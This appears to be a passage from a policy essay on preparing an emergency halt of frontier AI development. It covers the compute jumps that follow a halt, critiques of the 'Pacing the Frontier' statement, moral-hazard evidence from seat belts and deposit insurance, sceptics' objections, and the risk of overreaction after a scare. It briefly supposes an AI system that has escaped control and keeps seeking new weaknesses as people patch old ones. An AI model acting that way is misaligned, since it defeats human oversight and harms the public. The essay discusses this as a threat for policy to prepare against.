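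The jump in effective compute grows quickly with the length of the halt. The last column of the table assumes that each year the chip supply grows 1.5-fold instead of 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency grows 1.3-fold instead of threefold.

| Length of halt | Jump at the usual rates | Jump if both slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.5-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 years | 56-fold | 4-fold |
| 3 years | 420-fold | 7-fold |

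Companies that kept earning money from customers during a halt could afford to keep buying chips and would have a reason to. This would limit the economic damage, but progress could then jump further when the halt ended. If investors panicked and companies cancelled their data centres, the economic damage would be much worse and the jump smaller. A government that wanted to limit the damage would therefore need a plan to end the halt in stages, and perhaps a limit on new chips if it expected the halt to last years. A halt of a few weeks would hardly have this problem.

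### Preparing instead of acting

Nate Soares of MIRI was glad that the statement *Pacing the Frontier* existed but criticised it clause by clause, in comments that thezvi reproduces. He objects that the phrase "to realize AI's potential" treats AI as a good thing that only needs some care. He also thinks security measures and oversight would be futile once recursive self-improvement was well under way. He would have preferred the statement to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

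thezvi prefers Soares's wording but thinks the word "stop" would have cost many signatures. Security measures can also be necessary without being sufficient. On this view the statement was worth weakening because more people signed it, which is true only if the signatures lead to something. One of thezvi's readers compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little influence on policy. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that statements like this one give them cover to act.

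People who want to stop now can still support preparation. PauseAI thinks development should already be paused, and it has a team working on how to build a pause button. But politicians could use preparation as an excuse. A government that had funded a testing body and run a drill could claim to be dealing with the problem while development sped up.

Developers might also take more risks if they expected a halt to protect them. Evidence from other safety measures is mixed. Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) found that US safety rules for cars had not reduced road deaths, apparently because better-protected drivers took more risks. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) found that seat belts saved lives, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving.

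Deposit insurance is a more worrying example. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, studied 61 countries and found that it tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak. Insured depositors have less reason to watch what their bank does with their money.

AI companies are more like banks than drivers, because other people would bear most of the losses from a catastrophe. There is therefore a serious risk that companies will become complacent if a government advertises an emergency halt but supervises them poorly. Placing evaluators inside the companies and making failed drills public would reduce this risk, but would do little to stop a government from using the emergency halt as an excuse to wait.

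### People who doubt the danger

The Internet Governance Project rejects the premise that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. It points out that three years after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, humanity has survived and unemployment is low. This is little evidence about AI systems that don't exist yet, but it is evidence against predictions of disaster by now. Giansiracusa thinks the growing share of code written by AI shows that the technology is helpful, not that a great leap is coming. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed weakens this argument, though it does not show that the acceleration will continue.

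The project's objection about enforcement is stronger. It once promoted an international body for identifying who was behind cyberattacks, and found it easier to work out what the body should do than to get rival states to commit to it. Better verification could also fail to win their commitment. Giansiracusa also saw "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Karpf reports that Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay calling for slower development, but this is weak evidence against the prediction because the response doesn't commit Musk to anything. Verification research is cheap enough to be worth funding even if a treaty is unlikely, but these doubts are a good reason not to spend billions on equipment before any government has shown interest in an agreement.

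Other sceptics would put the effort into something else. Huddleston argues in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (2026) that there are better ways to deal with the risks than shutting down innovation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to come slowly because people and organisations will take time to adapt. They call societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

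The Institute for Progress supports both readiness and resilience, and argues that with more resilience, AI would have to become more dangerous before pacing was necessary. If companies and governments had secured their software and could quickly patch new flaws, it says, the US government would not have needed to restrict access to Claude Mythos. Such restrictions gain only a little time, because Chinese and open-weight models are typically about eight months behind the frontier.

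The case for resilience is strongest against misuse by people. The institute thinks defences against biological attacks cost more and take longer to prepare than the attacks themselves, so it recommends starting early, including spending $80 million a year on a system to detect new pathogens. Resilience would probably help less against an AI system that had escaped control and could look for new weaknesses as people fixed the old ones. At these prices a government could easily afford both resilience and preparations for a halt, and a halt would give it more time to build the defences.

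### What an unprepared government might do after a scare

A government that has not prepared for a pause may still act. The Institute for Progress fears that politicians under pressure would turn to a ban on AI data centres, which some have already proposed. Kratz told Reuters that he was more worried about regulatory overreaction than about slower development, so at least some investors should prefer a narrow, prepared halt.

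The June order against Anthropic gives this argument some support. It covered only foreign nationals, but every customer lost access to the two models. A government with a tested procedure might have found a narrower solution.

Preparation could also make overreaction more likely, because officials with a halt ready may use it after a scare they would otherwise have let pass. An agency could order a prepared halt the same day, while a ban on data centres would face months of debate in Congress. The risk is tolerable if the first order expires within weeks unless someone can justify renewing it. A ban that Congress passed in a panic, by contrast, would stay in force until Congress repealed it.
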